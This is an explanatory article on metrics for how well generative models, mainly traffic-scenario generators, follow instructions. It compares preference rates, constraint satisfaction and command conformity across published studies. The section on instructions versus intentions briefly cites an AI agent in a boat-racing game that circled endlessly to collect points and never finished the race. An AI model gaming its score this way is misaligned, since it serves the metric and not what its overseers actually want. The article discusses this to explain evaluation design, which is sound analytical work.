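# Measuring how well generative models follow natural-language instructions: preference rates, constraint satisfaction and command conformity

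## What is being measured, and three ways to measure it

A generative model is a computer system trained on large amounts of existing content to produce new content, such as text, images, code or simulated traffic. Its controllability is the extent to which it produces the desired output for a given instruction or constraint. The term applies both to a chatbot asked for a 50-word summary and to a driving simulator asked for a left turn in heavy traffic. Measuring controllability means judging how well the output matches the instruction.

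Researchers first worked on a narrower version of the problem, in which the user picks a value from a fixed menu. Some of them trained language models on special codes that stand for topics. Others used a classifier to shift the model's next-word probabilities toward, say, positive sentiment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* that the classifier approach had only worked for a small set of attributes. Systems with a fixed menu are easy to score because the evaluator knows in advance what to look for in every output. For "sentiment = positive", the evaluator reports the share of outputs that a sentiment classifier labels positive.

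No single classifier can score free-form instructions, because the topic and the prohibition change from one instruction to the next. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the model is given three sentences about British citizens and an instruction to continue the list without mentioning any politician. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continued with William Lamb, a home secretary and prime minister, which is on topic but breaks the rule. To keep scoring automatic, the researchers built their instructions from two databases, WordNet and Wikidata. Wikidata has a list of names under "politician", so a program can search the output for those names. An output succeeds only if it passes both the topic check and the prohibition check. Chen and colleagues concede that the databases do not contain every relevant entity, so a politician missing from the list would not be detected.

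Instructions from ordinary users do not come with database entries, so someone has to read each instruction, split it into separate requirements, and decide what counts as meeting each one. Some words will be vague, and the text will leave out part of what the user wants. Researchers have made these choices in many ways, which is probably the main reason there are so many metrics.

### A taxonomy from driving tests

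Controllability matters in testing self-driving cars because an engineer who needs a left turn across dense traffic will find a scene of something else of little use, however realistic it is. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies that use generative models for such testing, mostly to create traffic scenarios. They found more than 160 metrics, excluding those that the original papers did not explain well enough, and grouped them under six qualities: realism, diversity, effectiveness (whether the scenarios expose failures), controllability, criticality (how dangerous the scenarios are) and efficiency.

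Song and colleagues distinguish three groups of controllability metrics. Accuracy-based metrics measure whether the model correctly extracts the road layout or the vehicles from an input such as an accident report. Correctness-based metrics, such as success and error rates, measure whether the output is valid and runs in the simulator. Alignment-based metrics compare the output with what the user specified, and most of the studies that evaluated controllability used one of these.

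The alignment-based group contains a wide mix of metrics, including rule or constraint satisfaction (four studies), preference rate (two), conformity of command (two) and matching rate (one). Most of the others occur only once. They include a score from the object detector YOLO for whether the requested objects are in the requested places, a clarity grade from GPT-4, the error in predicting user-specified actions, and the error in reconstructing a scene from an image. Collision rate is also in this group, although it appears under realism, effectiveness and criticality too. A low collision rate can indicate realistic traffic, while a high one can indicate a demanding test. Like any metric, it measures controllability only when the evaluator compares the result with an instruction, such as a request for a particular level of risk or for a crash.

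Song and colleagues' grouping is reasonable, but it is not a standard. Another survey, *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), defines controllability in nearly the same way, as the ability to follow user-specified constraints and control signals, but its key metrics include traffic flow compliance, object-detection accuracy and the similarity between image and prompt as measured by CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into a shared numerical space. Three of Song and colleagues' alignment-based measures (preference rate, constraint satisfaction and command conformity) closely resemble measures used in work on text, images, software agents and robots.

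### The three formulas

The preference rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which one system's output comes out as the better match. Researchers who study chat models call it the win rate. If system A has $W$ wins, $L$ losses and $T$ ties against system B, the usual formula gives half credit for a tie:

$$\text{preference rate of A} = \frac{W + T/2}{W + L + T}$$

Papers count ties differently, and the choice changes the preference rate quite a lot. Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of outputs twice, with the order swapped the second time. It picks A both times in 40 pairs, picks B both times in 30, calls a tie both times in 10, and changes its verdict when the order changes in the remaining 20.

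- *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) counts order-dependent verdicts as ties and uses the formula above, which gives A (40 + 15)/100 = 0.55.
- *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) discards the unstable pairs and gives no credit for a tie, so A gets 40/80 = 0.50.
- *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores, counts a tie as a win for neither side. By that rule A gets 40/100 = 0.40.

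A is ahead of B under all of these rules. But the two systems' rates add up to one only under the half-credit rule, so 0.5 means "no difference" only under that rule. A reader who sees 0.40 without knowing which rule was used would conclude that A lost.

The constraint satisfaction rate starts from a list of constraints, each a single stated requirement that an output can satisfy or violate. Let instruction $i$ have $n_i$ constraints, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the output satisfies constraint $j$ and 0 if not. Over $m$ instructions there are two basic rates:

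$$\text{share of constraints satisfied} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i} n_i} \qquad\qquad \text{all-satisfied rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} s_{ij}$$

The product in the all-satisfied rate is 1 only if every constraint of that instruction holds. *CFBench* (2024), a benchmark for language models, uses a variant of the more lenient rate. It calculates the share of constraints satisfied within each instruction, then averages those shares over instructions. The result can differ from the pooled share when instructions have different numbers of constraints. For example, if one instruction has two constraints, both satisfied, and another has eight, of which four are satisfied, the pooled share is 6/10 = 0.60, the average of the two shares is 0.75, and the all-satisfied rate is 0.50.

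The ranking of models can depend on which rate a paper reports. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 language models writing tasks with between one and twelve constraints each. With eight constraints, the models satisfied about 41% of the individual constraints, but only 5.7% of the answers satisfied all eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of the 15 by the share of answers that satisfied every constraint, but eleventh by the share of individual constraints satisfied. Vasileva argues that the stricter rate is the one that matters in deployment, where all the constraints have to hold at once. That seems right for a data format that another program has to read, but less clearly right for a letter that is four words over its limit.

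*StructFlowBench* (2025) criticises the lenient rate for treating every constraint as equally important and the strict rate for ignoring partial success. It proposes a weighted share, in which more important types of constraint count for more, though someone has to choose the weights. Both rates also depend on which constraints are included in the denominator. *OctoBench* (2026), which applies them to coding agents, leaves out conditional requirements whose condition never arose. An agent therefore earns no credit for obeying a rule about deleting files if it never had a file to delete.

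Command conformity is the share of commands whose named things and quantities appear in the output:

$$\text{command conformity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the output for command $i$ contains everything the command named, and 0 otherwise. Song and colleagues took the label from two papers by Qiujing Lu and colleagues on generating driving tests. *Multimodal Large Language Model Driven Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports conformity as separate accuracies for the type of scene, the number of lanes and the number of vehicles. *Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) extends this to attributes of vehicles and static objects such as road obstacles.

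Such a score depends on what the output is compared with. In these systems, a language model first expands the user's short request into a detailed description, and other components build the scene from that. If evaluators compare the scene with the description instead of the request, the score does not reflect mistakes made during the expansion.

"Three lanes" is also a constraint, so the two measures overlap. In practice, they differ in what evaluators check. Conformity covers things one can point to or count in the finished output, whereas a constraint can also be a prohibition or a limit on behaviour over time.

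### One command, three scores

Suppose an engineer types "a dense three-lane road, the car turns left, nobody exceeds 15 m/s". The scenes and scores that follow are invented. If "dense" means at least 20 vehicles, the command contains four constraints: three lanes, at least 20 vehicles, a left turn and a speed limit. Constraint satisfaction covers all four. Command conformity covers only the first three, which name something to find in the scene. For the preference rate, ten people compare each scene with one fixed scene from an older generator and pick the one that better matches the command.

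| | Scene A | Scene B | Scene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Car turns left | yes | yes | yes |
| Highest speed | 15.4 m/s | 4 m/s | 14 m/s |
| Wins / ties / losses against the rival | 6 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 / 7 | 8 / 1 / 1 |
| Preference rate | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Constraints satisfied | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All satisfied | no | yes | no |
| Command conformity | 1 | 1 | 0 |

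The viewers like scene C best, presumably because few people count lanes in a busy picture. Scene B scores highest on constraint satisfaction, but the viewers like it least because all of its traffic moves slowly for no visible reason. Scenes A and B get the same conformity score, and C fails.

It is also a bit odd that A and C tie on constraints, since each loses one point even though scene A misses the speed limit by only 0.4 m/s and scene C lacks an entire lane. Vasileva's programs capture near misses by recording a partial score alongside the pass or fail. For example, a text of 48 words against a target of 50 scores about 0.96 but still fails.

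### The instruction and the intention behind it

Scene B does everything the command literally requires, and it is hard to imagine that the engineer wanted it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, has a vocabulary for this. Gabriel's subject is what AI systems ought to align with, not how to score their output, but the distinctions carry over. A system aligned with instructions does what the person tells it to do. A system aligned with expressed intentions does what the person means. One aligned with revealed preferences does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer. (Gabriel goes on to informed preferences, interests and values, which go beyond controllability, because they allow for the user being wrong about what to ask for.)

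The standard warning against following instructions literally is the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. Gabriel adds a case from a boat-racing video game, in which an AI agent trained to maximise its score circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Closing what Gabriel calls the "instruction-intention gap" may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that let people understand what a phrase implies. For example, an engineer who limits the speed to 15 m/s is implying an ordinary city street. Any human driver would understand this, although none of the four constraints includes it.

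Constraint satisfaction and command conformity both measure agreement with the instruction. They capture the user's intention only to the extent that the user wrote it down and the evaluator turned it into checks. Song and colleagues describe their alignment-based group of metrics in terms of user intent, but many of these metrics, such as counts of lanes and vehicles, capture only what the user stated.

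The preference rate can pick up the unstated part, as with the crawling traffic, but a choice between two outputs resembles a revealed preference, and Gabriel gives several reasons for distrusting those. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour, so a vote for scene C might reflect its density, its smooth left turn, or the colour of the cars. Choices also provide information only about situations that people encounter, and therefore little about rare ones such as emergencies, which matter when testing cars. And people sometimes choose badly, even to their own harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point, noting that a person may click on a link even though doing so neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

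The person who compares the outputs is often not the person who wrote the command, a further complication that does not arise in Gabriel's one-person, one-agent cases. The preference rate then measures the rater's guess at what the writer intended, mixed with the rater's own taste.

### Programs, model judges and people

All of these formulas take verdicts as given, and one source of verdicts is a programmatic check, a piece of code that decides whether an output satisfies a constraint. Vasileva wrote such checks for 36 types of constraint, including forbidden letters, exact paragraph counts and sentences that must correctly state their own length. A check always gives the same answer the same verdict, and it costs almost nothing to run. In a traffic simulator, a check can read each vehicle's speed directly. In a photograph, it first needs an object detector to find the vehicles, so the detector's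 mistakes carry over into the verdicts. The larger limitation is that somebody must be able to write the requirement as code, which is easy for "at most 15 m/s", arbitrary for "dense" and close to hopeless for "looks like a normal city street".

A model judge is a language model, or a vision-language model for tasks with images, that grades an output or chooses between two. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses a pairwise setup, in which the judge receives a task and two candidate outputs and returns A, B or Tie. The study controls the order of the candidates to measure whether position affects the verdict. In OctoBench, the judge marks each item on a checklist as satisfied or not.

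Judges can assess requirements that no program could check, but they make errors. Vasileva avoided using judges because they have trouble with many simultaneous constraints in the same cases where the models under test fail most. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) adds that high overall accuracy can hide weak detection of violations, because most constraints in a typical answer hold. If 90 of 100 constraints hold, a judge that always answers "satisfied" is right 90% of the time but detects none of the 10 violations.

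Human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, but some of what they respond to may be impossible to write down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) divides preference into three parts that match the graders fairly naturally: programs for what is verifiable, model judges with written criteria for what people can articulate, and human choices for the tacit remainder. Replacing the judge with others of 12 to 27 billion parameters, from different model families, changed the performance of the paper's criteria-based model by a few hundredths at most. This is some evidence that weak judges don't fully explain the remainder, at least at that size. In the driving studies, Song and colleagues list both the preference rate and the matching rate as human evaluations.

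## Human preference rates in traffic scenes generated from text

Researchers who generate traffic from text turned to human raters because they had no correct answers to score against. Large driving datasets recorded how vehicles moved but lacked descriptions, so there was no reference scene for a sentence like "the ego vehicle turns left". (The ego vehicle is the one that the self-driving system under test controls.) Later studies followed the example of *Language Conditioned Traffic Generation* (Tan, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023), which presented LCTGen.

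LCTGen works in three stages. First, GPT-4 translates the description into lists of whole numbers. Six numbers describe the road: the number of lanes in each of four directions, the distance to the nearest intersection and the ego vehicle's lane. Eight more describe each vehicle, including its distance from the ego vehicle in 20-metre bands, its speed in bands of 2.5 m/s, and one action for each of the next four seconds, such as a left turn or a stop. Second, a search compares the road numbers with about 68,000 sections of real road maps and picks one of the closest matches at random. Third, a neural network places the vehicles on that map and generates five seconds of movement.

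Only the network needs training, and it is trained without text. A program computes numbers describing the vehicles in recorded traffic, and the network learns to rebuild the recording from them. Tan and colleagues also use this reconstruction as an automatic test. LCTGen's average error in vehicle paths is about an eighth of TrafficGen's, an earlier system that generates traffic from a map alone. But the test skips the GPT-4 stage, so it doesn't measure whether a scene matches a sentence.

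### The LCTGen study

Tan and colleagues recruited 12 people and gave each of them the same 78 descriptions. Thirty-eight were crash reports from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, often a long paragraph each. The researchers wrote the other 40 by combining up to four attributes: how dense the traffic is, where the other vehicles are, how fast they move, and what the ego vehicle does.

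For each description, a rater saw two scenes in random order, one from LCTGen and one from either TrafficGen or MotionCLIP. The rater chose the better match, or "unsure", and then scored each scene from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the text. MotionCLIP is a method for generating human body movement from text, which the researchers adapted to traffic.

| | Crash reports | Attribute descriptions |
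|---|---|---|
| LCTGen preferred over TrafficGen | 92.35% | 90.48% |
| LCTGen preferred over MotionCLIP | 95.29% | 95.60% |
| Mean score, LCTGen | 3.86 | 4.29 |
| Mean score, TrafficGen | 1.58 | 2.43 |
| Mean score, MotionCLIP | 1.65 | 2.10 |

With 12 raters, each rival should have 456 votes on crash reports and 480 on attributes. None of the four percentages matches a whole number of votes out of those totals, so the researchers probably left out the "unsure" answers.

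Because the crash reports are so long, the raters compared the scenes with both the text and a diagram of the crash, which none of the systems received. LCTGen's lists of numbers also leave out some details in the reports, such as daylight or a dry road surface. A high score for a crash report therefore means something like "the vehicles move as in the diagram".

### Weak rivals

TrafficGen receives no text, so the 92.35% preference rate for LCTGen partly reflects the fact that only one of the two systems had the description. The result shows that LCTGen's scenes depend on the description in roughly the right way, but any system that can interpret some of the text should also beat TrafficGen.

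TrafficGen did get some information about the description indirectly. To keep the comparison fair, Tan and colleagues gave it the map that LCTGen had picked and the same number of vehicles, both of which depend on the description. If the text asks for very dense traffic, for example, GPT-4 should list many vehicles, and TrafficGen then places just as many. This may be one reason why TrafficGen scores better on attribute descriptions than on crash reports.

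Sharing the map also means that an error in it favours neither system. If the description calls for four lanes and LCTGen's search step returns a road with two, both scenes have the same mistake, which gives the rater no reason to prefer either. The preference rate can therefore stay at 90% or more even if every scene has the wrong road, and only the 1 to 5 scores can reflect the error.

MotionCLIP looks like a fairer baseline than TrafficGen because it receives the text, but a rule-based program wrote its training descriptions, which list density, positions, speed and ego motion in a fixed format. These resemble the attribute descriptions but are very different from crash reports. Even on attributes, MotionCLIP's mean score was lower than TrafficGen's (2.10 against 2.43), and raters slightly favoured TrafficGen when they compared the two directly. MotionCLIP seems to have made little use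 of the text, though having to decide the number of vehicles itself probably also hurt its results. Tan and colleagues describe LCTGen as the first model of its kind, so a strong text-driven baseline may not have existed.

### Why 456 votes are worth fewer

If the 456 votes on crash reports were independent, the usual 95% margin of error around 92.35% would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9235 \times 0.0765}{456}} \approx 0.024,$$

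or 2.4 percentage points. But the votes come in groups of 12 about the same description. If LCTGen's car turns the wrong way in one scene, all 12 raters can see it, and their votes are largely one piece of evidence repeated 12 times. A standard correction replaces the number of votes $n$ with an effective number

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of votes per description and $\rho$ is the correlation between two raters' votes on the same description. Tan and colleagues do not report $\rho$. If it were 0.3, the 456 votes would be worth about 106 independent ones and the margin would grow to 5.1 points. If the raters always agreed, the votes would be worth 38, one per crash report, and the margin would be 8.5 points.

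The votes are also grouped by person. A rater who mostly looks at the number of cars will do so in all 78 cases, and collecting more votes from the same 12 people would not reduce the effect of that habit on the preference rate.

According to the study's appendix, the raters' scores for a single case had an average standard deviation of between 0.64 and 0.87 points, depending on the system and the type of description. The raters mostly agreed with one another, and Tan and colleagues conclude that LCTGen is better "with high confidence levels". This agreement supports the scores for these 78 cases, but it is little evidence of how LCTGen would do on new descriptions. It also means that each extra rater adds less information.

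Even with a margin of 8.5 points, LCTGen's preference rate is far above 50%, so the winner is not in doubt. The margin does matter for small differences, such as the one between 92.35% and 90.48%.

### What a preference rate leaves out

LCTGen's score rises from 3.86 on crash reports to 4.29 on attribute descriptions, but its preference rate over TrafficGen falls slightly. TrafficGen's score rises by more, which narrows the gap between them. The preference rate reflects this gap, so it does not show how good either system is.

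A simple model makes this exact. Suppose every scene either fits its description or doesn't. Raters pick the fitting scene when only one fits, and toss a coin when both fit or neither does. Let $p$ be the share of system A's scenes that fit and $q$ the share of system B's. Then

$$\text{preference rate of A} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}.$$

The preference rate depends only on the difference between how often A's scenes fit the text and how often B's do. If A's scenes fit 95% of the time and B's 55%, the rate is 0.70. It is also 0.70 if A's scenes fit 40% of the time and B's never do. An engineer could use A in the first case, but in the second would have to throw away most of its scenes.

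*Language-Driven Interactive Traffic Trajectory Generation* (2024) reports both kinds of number. It introduces InteractTraj, which also uses a language model to turn text into numbers, but adds codes for each vehicle's position relative to the ego vehicle at each second. In the first of its two user studies, 31 people each saw 40 commands, each with one scene from InteractTraj and one from LCTGen, and chose the scene that better fitted the command. They preferred InteractTraj in 73.7% of the 1,240 choices, and in at least 66.9% of the choices for every type of interaction.

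In the second study, 28 people answered yes or no to whether scenes generated from 50 descriptions fulfilled those descriptions. They said yes to 72.4% of InteractTraj's scenes and 31.5% of LCTGen's. With these shares, the formula gives a preference rate of 70%, fairly close to the 73.7% from the first study, although the people and descriptions were different. The yes/no figures are more useful to someone choosing a tool because they show that people judged more than a quarter of InteractTraj's scenes not to fulfil their descriptions.

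The choice of commands also shaped the result. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write descriptions of interactions such as overtaking, merging and yielding. InteractTraj's extra codes are meant to represent such interactions, and its prompt describes to the language model what overtaking and merging look like. LCTGen would probably have done better on commands such as "the traffic is sparse" and "the car turns left". One of the published examples reads "The sedan yields to the oncoming ambulance", but InteractTraj's codes have no entry for the type of vehicle, so a rater who answers yes is judging only the yielding.

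In both studies, the texts didn't come from users who wanted a particular scene. GPT-4 wrote some of the descriptions, LCTGen's attribute descriptions combine random values, and the crash investigators were recording what had happened. The raters could therefore compare a scene only with its text, since there was no user's intention to consider.

### LCTGen as the baseline

Ding, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *RealGen*, also compared their system with LCTGen. The user gives RealGen example scenes rather than a sentence, such as scenes tagged "right turn", and the system retrieves similar recordings and combines their behaviour into a new scene. Ding and colleagues write that there is no automatic way to evaluate controllability, so they follow Tan and colleagues' protocol, in which raters choose between two scenes and score each one, here from 0 to 5. The main text does not give the number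 of raters.

The raters preferred RealGen in 91.7% of comparisons for right turns, 97.8% for left lane changes, 93.3% for right lane changes and 100% for driving straight. RealGen's mean scores for these manoeuvres were between 3.94 and 4.27, and LCTGen's were between 2.00 and 2.42.

LCTGen won more than 90% of its comparisons in one study and lost more than 90% in most categories of another. These results are compatible because the rivals were different. The drop in LCTGen's mean score from about 4 to about 2 is more surprising, because the score was supposed to be an absolute measure. Several things changed between the studies, including the scale, the driving dataset and the requests. My guess is that contrast matters too, because raters in both studies scored two scenes side by side, and a mediocre scene looks better next to a random one than next to a good one.

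Raters preferred LCTGen to TrafficGen and InteractTraj to LCTGen, but these two preference rates aren't enough to calculate how often raters would prefer InteractTraj to TrafficGen. That calculation requires further assumptions, such as those used to rank many chat models from pairwise votes.

### Asking whether the scene matches

The yes/no question in the InteractTraj study gives a matching rate, the share of outputs that raters judge to match the command. *Editable Scene Simulation for Autonomous Driving via Collaborative LLM-Agents* (2024) uses the same kind of measure for ChatSim, a system in which several language-model agents divide up the work of editing recorded street scenes from a user's instructions. For example, a user can ask it to remove all the cars and add a Porsche driving the wrong way.

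The researchers asked raters whether the added vehicles' motion matched the intent of the command and fitted the lane map. They compared ChatSim with two baselines they designed: GPT2Motion, in which the language model returns the vehicle's coordinates directly, and GPT2Code, in which it writes a program that computes them.

| | Straight | Left turn | Right turn | Speed | Within the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
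| GPT2Motion | 0.595 | 0.119 | 0.167 | 0.345 | 0.277 |
| GPT2Code | 0.738 | 0.559 | 0.536 | 0.893 | 0.214 |
| ChatSim | 0.988 | 0.940 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 1.000 |

The main text does not give the number of raters here either, but 13 of the 15 figures match multiples of 1/84 after rounding, which suggests that each figure is based on 84 judgements.

Weak baselines distort a matching rate less than a preference rate. ChatSim's 0.940 for left turns would mean the same if both baselines had been excellent, provided the raters judged each motion separately. Asking separate questions also shows where a system fails. GPT2Code usually got the speed right, but its vehicles stayed on the road only about a fifth of the time, and a single preference vote would not have shown the difference. However, a matching rate depends heavily on how hard the commands are. "Drive straight" is easy, and when rates are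 near 1, good systems are hard to tell apart, though preference votes can still separate two systems that both satisfy every command.

ChatSim's evaluation also includes a preference vote on how realistic the lighting of inserted cars looks. Its method got 43.1% of the votes, against 37.3% and 19.5% for two others. That share was enough to win among three options, but a two-way vote would require more than 50%. The raters did not compare the picture with a command, so the vote does not measure how well ChatSim follows instructions.

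### Since 2024

It is unclear how far newer text-to-traffic work has moved from human panels to model judges. The GPT-4 grade in Song and colleagues' survey is for clarity, and a clear scene can still fail to match the text. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review that covers LCTGen, InteractTraj, ChatSim and RealGen, concludes that the field lacks metrics and pipelines that measure both constraint satisfaction and realism.

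Researchers should check a model judge against human raters before it replaces them, and a study like LCTGen's would be a good place to do so. Because all 12 raters judged every pair, researchers could calculate how often a single rater agrees with the majority of the other 11 and require the judge to agree with the majority at least as often. Comparing average preference rates would not be enough, because a judge could prefer LCTGen in 92% of pairs and still disagree with people about which 8% LCTGen lost.

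For some systems, much of the checking may not need any judge. *Traffic Scene Generation from Natural Language Description for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a system with fixed lists of road users, from ambulances to cyclists, and actions, such as turning left, stopping or blocking the ego vehicle. In a simulator, a program could check whether an ambulance is present and whether it turned left. People would then only have to judge the parts of a request that the lists don't cover.

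## Rule satisfaction in traffic simulation

A program that can check whether simulated traffic obeys a rule can also help generate traffic that does. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) built Controllable Traffic Generation (CTG) on this idea in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*. Researchers in this area usually call constraints "rules" and mostly report how badly the traffic breaks them, rather than what share it satisfies.

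### Robustness

CTG's rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. The notation combines simple comparisons, such as "speed is below 15 m/s", using words like "not", "and", "always" and "eventually". It can express both a speed limit, which has to hold at every moment, and a stop sign, which only requires a car to stand still at some point. CTG's stop-sign rule is roughly "always, if a vehicle is in the stop region, it eventually stands still there for a set time".

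Each formula has a robustness, the margin by which the traffic meets the rule. A positive robustness means that the traffic obeys the rule, and a negative one means that it breaks it. For a speed limit $v_{\max}$ and speeds $v_t$,

$$\text{robustness} = \min_t \,(v_{\max} - v_t).$$

The formula for an "always" rule takes the minimum margin over time because a violation at any moment breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins.

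Suppose the limit is 15 m/s and a car drives at 12, 14, 16 and 13 m/s in four successive steps. The margins are 3, 1, −1 and 2, so the robustness is −1. The car breaks the limit in 25% of the steps and fails a yes-or-no check. Other speeds show how differently these numbers behave:

| Speeds (m/s) | Robustness | Steps in violation | Average excess (m/s) | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 14, 16, 13 | −1 | 25% | 0.25 | no |
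| 16, 16, 16, 16 | −1 | 100% | 1 | no |
| 12, 14, 35, 13 | −20 | 25% | 5 | no |
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 1 | 0% | 0 | yes |

Robustness treats a brief lapse and constant speeding alike if the worst moment is the same. The share of steps in violation treats 16 m/s and 35 m/s alike. CTG uses robustness to generate traffic, but its speed-limit results are based on the excess. (The printed formula adds up the excess over vehicles and time steps. The follow-up paper on CTG++ describes the measure as an average, which fits the size of the numbers better.)

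### How CTG steers the traffic

CTG uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The researchers trained it on nuScenes, a dataset with 5.5 hours of recorded traffic from two cities. To generate a vehicle's movement, the model starts with random accelerations and turning rates and removes the noise over 100 steps. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts the results into positions and speeds, so cars can't slide sideways.

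CTG applies the rule at each step of the clean-up. It computes the robustness of the current movement and its gradient, the direction of change that raises robustness fastest, then shifts the movement slightly in that direction. A cap on the shift keeps the movement close to the diffusion model's output. In the example above, the gradient depends only on the moment at 16 m/s, so the shift would make the car accelerate less just before that moment. CTG also generates several candidates and keeps the one that best satisfies the rule.

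The diffusion model is trained only on recordings, so a user can change the rule without retraining the model. But the rule can favor motion that is unlikely under the model.

### What obeying a rule costs

Zhong and colleagues tested CTG on 100 nuScenes scenes, simulating 20 seconds of each. They measured rule violation, failure rate (the share of vehicles that collide or leave the road) and realism deviation, which compares the simulated and recorded distributions of forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Lower is better for all three. The table gives each measure for the diffusion model alone and then for CTG with the rule.

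| Rule | Rule violation | Realism deviation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.396 → 0.359 | 0.301 → 0.165 |
| Target speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.396 → 0.855 | 0.301 → 0.179 |
| No collision | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.396 → 0.569 | 0.301 → 0.271 |
| No driving off the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.396 → 0.501 | 0.301 → 0.455 |
| Reach a waypoint | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.396 → 0.564 | 0.301 → 0.387 |

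The speed limit improves the other two numbers here, partly because the researchers chose a limit that three quarters of the moving vehicles in the recorded scene were already below. The target speed, which is half of each vehicle's recorded speed, as in a traffic jam, more than doubles the realism deviation. Some of that increase comes from the request itself, since a jam should look different from the free-flowing traffic in the recording. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) also describe user control and realism as conflicting objectives, and say the conflict is worse in safety-critical scenes.

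The off-road rule is the least successful. It barely reduces off-road driving, and the failure rate rises from 30% to 46%, perhaps because vehicles that swerve back onto the road hit others.

CTG can also enforce a rule more strongly by taking more gradient steps at each denoising stage. In the speed-limit test, going from one gradient step to five cut the average excess speed by about 3 millimetres per second, from 0.0189 to 0.0156 m/s. But the realism deviation rose from 0.359 to 0.456, and the failure rate rose from 16.5% to 19.7%. This seems like a bad trade, yet the five-step version would look better if judged only by its rule score.

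The baselines show the same problem on a larger scale. Zhong and colleagues adjusted the output of three existing traffic models to satisfy the same rules. For the speed limit, this reduced the violation to between 0.033 and 0.042, not far from CTG's 0.019. But between 33% and 49% of the vehicles crashed or left the road, compared with 16.5% with CTG.

The realism deviation is also incomplete, because it covers only accelerations and jerk. When the researchers trained a variant of CTG on the vehicles' accelerations and turning rates but not on the resulting positions, the realism deviation fell to 0.206, an improvement, but the failure rate rose to 28%.

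### From a request to a loss function

CTG requires someone who can write the rule in formal notation. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion*, replaced this person with GPT-4. Their system, CTG++, gives GPT-4 the user's request, a list of helper functions and two worked examples. GPT-4 returns a loss function, which is code that should give zero when the traffic does what the user asked and a larger number the further it is from doing so. For "vehicle 1 should always keep within 10-30m from vehicle 2", GPT-4's code gives 5 when the vehicles are 5 metres apart, 10 when they are 40 metres apart and 0 within the range, then averages these values over time. CTG++ steers its diffusion model towards a lower loss. Unlike CTG, it generates all the vehicles in a scene together, so they can react to one another.

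The researchers tested this request, a request for a collision between two vehicles, and six rules or pairs of rules from the CTG study. They compared CTG++ with CTG, BITS and BITS+opt, using the same loss functions for all of them. BITS is a traffic model that picks the best of several candidate movements according to the loss function, and BITS+opt also adjusts the chosen movement to reduce the loss.

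| | BITS | BITS+opt | CTG | CTG++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep within 10–30 m** | | | | |
| Average distance outside the range (m) | 2.615 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Failure rate | 0.183 | 0.240 | 0.343 | 0.173 |
| Realism deviation | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| **Collide** | | | | |
| Share of scenes without the collision | 0.660 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Failure rate | 0.176 | 0.277 | 0.356 | 0.264 |
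| Realism deviation | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.074 | 0.085 |

Three of the four systems keep the distance perfectly, so they have the same rule score. Their failure rates still differ, with twice as many vehicles crashing or leaving the road under CTG as under CTG++. The distance test was also fairly easy, because the researchers chose pairs of vehicles that were already 10 to 30 metres apart at the start and two seconds later. This left 40 of the 100 scenes.

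In the collision test, BITS has the lowest failure rate, mainly because it usually doesn't produce the requested collision. Crashes count as failures even when the user requested them, so a system that follows the instruction is likely to have a higher failure rate.

When the researchers repeated the tests three times with different random seeds, CTG++ had a clearly lower failure rate than CTG in all eight settings. On rule violation, it was clearly better on four measures and tied on six. However, the trade-off with realism remained. In the stop-sign test, vehicles' lowest speed inside the stop region averaged 0.41 m/s with CTG++ and 0.81 m/s with CTG, but CTG++ had nearly twice the realism deviation (0.076 against 0.040).

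### Satisfying the wrong rule

For the distance and collision requests, the researchers defined the violation measures themselves instead of relying on GPT-4's loss function, so a score of 0.000 means that the vehicles did stay in range or collide. A user who types a new request has only the loss, which can be zero even if GPT-4 misunderstood the request and the traffic follows a different rule from the one the user intended.

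Zhong and colleagues give an example in which vehicle 1 is behind vehicle 2, in the lane to its left, and should "cut in" ahead of it. The loss function GPT-4 generates penalises vehicle 1 for being behind but does not require it to change lanes. Vehicle 1 can therefore reach a loss of zero by overtaking in the left lane, without cutting in.

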